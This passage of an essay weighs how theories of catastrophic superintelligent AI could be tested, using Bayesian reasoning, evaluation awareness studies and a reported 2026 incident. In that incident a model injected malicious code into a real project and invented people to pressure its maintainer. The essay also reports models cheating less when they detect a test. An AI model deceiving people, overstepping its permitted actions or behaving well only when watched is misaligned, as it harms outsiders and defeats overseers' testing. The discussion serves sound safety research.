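Yudkowsky has argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict in which minute. But physicists know this because they have measured many such atoms. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it should appear next month, and critics reasonably expect a theory of AI to make similar predictions that can be checked sooner.

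Researchers can run such checks on both humans and current models. The critic who doubted Altair's comparison with computation asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents that applies to neither. If it does not apply to minds as messy as ours, it may not apply to the first powerful AIs, which could be just as messy. A defender can answer that the theory describes a limit that agents approach as they become more capable. Researchers could test this by measuring whether more capable models make more consistent choices.

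Some researchers already offer checkable predictions about how models learn. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a sequence *x* the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\to x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is a program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. No computer can carry out the method exactly. Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in reply to *Agent foundations* that he had predicted that language models would approximate it through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without further training.

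Wyeth tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, with 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones produced by random programs. GPT-2 predicted them almost as well as a model trained for the task, and much better than simple statistical methods. But that model had received only about a tenth of its usual training, and larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones. Wyeth concluded that the models might be doing something else that happens to work well.

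*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a formal argument for the same idea. It also derives a method of showing a model examples that expose the weaknesses in its current predictions, and reports experiments that support this method. Sterkenburg is more critical in *Solomonoff Induction*, extending an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the approach fails in its attempt to meet two plausible requirements for a universal predictor that involve computability. Sterkenburg also critically examines whether the approach can serve as an ideal for machine learning. The prediction concerns how models learn, and even if it is right, a system could predict sequences perfectly without wanting anything.

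The prediction of gravitational waves followed from equations that had passed other tests. The theorems behind expected utility are also secure, but they apply only to agents whose choices meet certain conditions. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which gave humans desires that would have been hard to predict from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They consider a child's upbringing a closer parallel. For example, people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too.

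This weakens the analogy with evolution, but the alternative is also imperfect, because children inherit social instincts that an AI may lack. The human example can also support opposite conclusions, depending on which facts one selects. Humans seize power and exterminate rivals, but most care about other people and have no wish to destroy the world.

Like string theory, which still lacks its full equations, theories of superintelligent agents have no agreed way to derive predictions. Yudkowsky often uses the word "consequentialism" for the way capable agents choose actions by their results. Wentworth thinks this differs from having a consistent utility function, while Ngo believes Yudkowsky regards the two as closely related. Wentworth knows of no good mathematical definition of consequentialism, and admits that this makes it hard to check whether two people mean the same thing by it. Until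 theorists have such a definition, they cannot independently derive the same prediction.

**Commitment.** In debates around 2008, Yudkowsky stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. AI then advanced rapidly because developers used far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his arguments about self-improvement had not been wrong, and that something else had happened first. He said he had always meant them to explain how an already capable AI could go much further. Ngo replied that an argument about the future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, so it can fail even if its reasoning about its own subject is sound.

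Yudkowsky acknowledged a mistake and said that the rise of deep learning had changed his views considerably. But he had not said beforehand what would count against his theory of agents. Wentworth did say this about his claims for bacteria. Defenders of the theory could do the same for AI by stating how often they expect models of a given ability to deceive their developers or resist correction, and what result would make them less worried. Their critics should do this too. Barnett and colleagues treat the good behaviour of current models as evidence of safety, but do not say how much bad behaviour would change their minds.

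AI differs most from string theory in how quickly the test is approaching. A collider that could reach the Planck scale may be centuries away, whereas AI models have become much more capable within a few years. Defenders of the theories are therefore not asking anyone to wait indefinitely, and both sides can make new predictions with each generation of models. But faster progress leaves less time for indirect tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe people will get only one try at the decisive test.

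## When the decisive test could be the catastrophe

A physicist who doubts string theory can safely suspend judgement until someone builds a large enough collider. Suspending judgement is not safe with theories that predict that a superintelligent agent would be catastrophic, because the decisive test is to build one. Developers who go ahead before the question is settled are acting as if those theories were false.

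A harmless superintelligence would show everyone that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong, but if they are right, nobody may be left to learn from the result. Before Trinity and the first collisions at the LHC, physicists could assess the risks by calculating from well-tested laws or looking at the effects of cosmic rays, but no natural superintelligence is known that researchers could observe in the same way.

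Experiments on AI also differ from those in physics in that an AI model, unlike a W boson, may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it could do both. Developers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first try.

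*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, illustrates the problem with a co-worker called Bob, whom someone wants to make dictator of a country. A cautious person might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good conduct there would be weak evidence of how he would behave with an army. The trial would still be useful, because if Bob did abuse his power over the town, nobody should make him dictator of the country.

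Researchers could try to improve the trial by reading an AI's internal states, or by tricking a weak AI into believing it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first method relies on an untested theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and that the second works only on AIs dumb enough to be fooled.

In their other example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the Earth if it fails. Scientists discover Newton's laws, confirm them in a thousand different areas and ask permission to launch. A regulator would have to refuse because of a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for the energy of motion is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the true energy is 3.2 times what the formula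 gives.

The example shows that a large body of evidence may not cover the conditions that matter. The same problem affects pessimists, who extrapolate from evolution and human behaviour to minds that nobody has observed. The example is therefore a better argument against launching than for any particular belief about what would happen.

### Whether intermediate stages close the gap

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between the two periods. They compare AI to a genetic engineering programme that makes people more intelligent over many generations. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but problems could be noticed and corrected in the many generations before that. Their example of an intermediate case is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage,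 and point out that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them in later versions.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds it unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break. Kraus suggests they may have in mind a threshold like the one between chimpanzee and human intelligence. Without such a threshold, using each generation of AI to make the next safer could keep working.

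In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even without a sudden jump, the stages before superintelligence may produce no clear alarm, because an AI a tenth of the way there does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker AI. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

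They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA engineers traced the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the next seven spacecraft sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out what caused it. The difference is real, but people can make a technology safer without fully understanding it. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

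Trial and error requires failures that people can see and survive. If an AI has dangerous goals and developers have an independent 50% chance of noticing them in each of ten generations, the chance that they miss the goals every time is about one in a thousand. But if the AI misbehaves only when it can win, developers have almost no chance of noticing in any generation, and ten generations are no better than one. Gradual progress therefore helps a great deal against careless or impulsive AIs but much less against patient ones. The comparison with Microsoft leaves this out, because Microsoft consists of people who can leak its plans and would themselves die in a catastrophe.

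AI developers already rely on gradual progress when they assess their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden problems are unlikely in newer ones. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. As with colliders, the chance that such an argument is flawed may matter more than the risk estimated from it.

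### How much good behaviour should reassure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether four leading AI models would engage in one kind of hidden misconduct, sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed case. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result like this should matter.

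Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 10 per cent in the theory that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. A present model then behaves well in a test. The chance of this was 0.95 if the theory is true and 0.99 if it is false:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx0.107$$

These odds correspond to a credence of about 9.6 per cent. The observation counts against the theory, but only slightly, because both views predicted it.

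If the theory is true, the model might suspect a test 90 per cent of the time, and behave well always when it does and half the time when it does not. The chance of good behaviour would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, which gives the 0.95. If the model always mistook the test for a real opportunity, this chance would fall to 0.50, so good behaviour would be more informative.

| Observation | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Credence afterwards |
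|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in an ordinary test | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.6% |
| Bad behaviour in an ordinary test | 0.05 | 0.01 | 36% |
| Good behaviour in a convincing test | 0.50 | 0.99 | 5.3% |
| Bad behaviour in a convincing test | 0.50 | 0.01 | 85% |

Five good results in independent convincing tests would lower the credence to about 0.4 per cent, whereas five in ordinary tests would leave it at 8.3 per cent. But a model that behaves well because it recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so repeating an ordinary test adds less than this calculation suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute the 0.50, because they think a weak AI might behave well in a test it believes is real and still have a superintelligent successor that behaves badly.

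### Models that recognise a test

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from the effect this has on its behaviour. A model that behaved the same way in either case could recognise every test without making the results less reliable. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

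*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the size of such an effect in a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2, given a task that tempted it to cheat, did so 34 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. An examiner whose test was obvious would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, and the model may have read the added line as a hint to behave well.

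### Harmful conduct in a live test

In July 2026 AISI tested how well several models could solve a difficult hacking exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and could not be certain when the model had thought it was in a test.

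Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the situation in a simulation, adding to the model's notes more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it kept attacking when they let it continue the task. It often justified this by claiming, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused it, though they have only indirect evidence.

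They then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, while newer Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or less. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were safer or were better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

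A model that suspects it is being tested may look more dangerous or safer than it is. It may do things to victims it thinks are fictional that it would not do to real people, or it may behave better because it thinks an examiner is judging its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

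Pessimists can read the incident as support for their theory, since the model deceived people without being told to, because deception seemed useful for its task. They expect a more capable AI to seek power for a similar reason. They can also point to AISI's admission that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse. Optimists can reply that the model was trying to finish an assigned exercise, which a faulty prompt had sometimes made seem impossible by permitted means, and showed no sign of wanting power for itself. They can also call the incident a good example of an intermediate stage, because a model misbehaved, people noticed and survived, and AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began to introduce live monitoring.

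Both readings are reasonable, so the incident should not fully persuade anyone of either side's view. It is stronger evidence against the view that present training reliably prevents harmful deception than for the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Anthropic made a similarly modest adjustment in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model, raising the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and citing uncertainty after the recent incidents.

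### Anthropic shadow

Humanity's long survival may seem reassuring too, though Tegmark and Bostrom discounted it in the case of colliders. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to other catastrophes. The name comes from "anthropic" reasoning about observers and has nothing to do with the company. Suppose a catastrophe happens with probability *P* and leaves observers in existence with probability *Q*. Among all the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

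$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this share is about 9 per cent. Observers who estimated the risk from how often such disasters appear in their past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If *Q* is zero, they would find no such disasters in their past, however great the danger had been.

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that this makes the historical record misleading. One objection is that the formula takes the existence of observers for granted, although their existence is itself evidence. If a world had an even chance of destruction in each of ten centuries, its chance of surviving all ten would be one in 1,024. A safe world would certainly survive, so survival is strong evidence that the world is safe. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and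 finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that, with enough inhabited planets, a few will survive by luck however dangerous the universe is. The dispute then depends on how people should reason about which planet they are on.

This dispute hardly affects the evidence from present AI. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's models are too weak to kill everyone, so no observers are missing from the record because such models wiped them out. The anthropic shadow would matter if people had already run several AIs capable of causing extinction and wanted to infer from their own survival that the next one was safe.

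### Caution without belief

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. These positions are consistent, because how much to believe a theory and what to do about it are separate questions. A precaution is worth taking if

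$$p\times r\times L>C$$

where *p* is the credence in the danger, *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the precaution. Suppose the danger is the death of all 8.3 billion people, the credence is 10 per cent and a delay would remove a tenth of the risk. The delay would then prevent 83 million deaths on average. After the good behaviour in the ordinary test, the figure would still be 80 million, so the test should make almost no difference to the decision.

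This calculation includes the size of the loss, but Bayes' rule does not. If the world's population doubled, the case for caution would be twice as strong, but the theory would be no more likely to be true. It is a mistake to cite the stakes as a reason to *believe* the theory, or to treat weak evidence for it as enough reason to ignore it.

Delay can also cause deaths. At a credence of 0.1 per cent, the same delay would prevent 830,000 deaths on average, so it would do more harm than good if it held back a medical advance that would have saved a million people. Delay does have the advantage that people can build an AI later but cannot undo an extinction. This advantage is greatest if researchers use the time for tests that could change someone's mind.

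Reasoning from high stakes may seem to justify acting on any alarming speculation. Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people otherwise. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on such reasoning, since they think a catastrophe is very likely. The problem is more serious for people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely but still want drastic precautions.

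The mugger's threat, like the dropped pencil in the debate over colliders, has no plausible mechanism. Theories of superintelligent agents do include a mechanism, and the July incident is some evidence for one part of it, that an AI may deceive people when this helps it finish a task. A credence of 10 per cent is also far higher than the mugger's odds, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. But there is no agreement on when a probability is too small to act on, and few people could say whether their own credence should be one in a hundred or one in a million.

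A sensible response is to demand more evidence for more burdensome precautions. Restricting a model's internet access during tests is easy and worthwhile even at a low credence. A much higher credence would be needed to justify the international treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would halt all research that could lead to superintelligence. They would object that easy measures remove almost none of the risk, in which case *r* is close to zero and their ease is no advantage.
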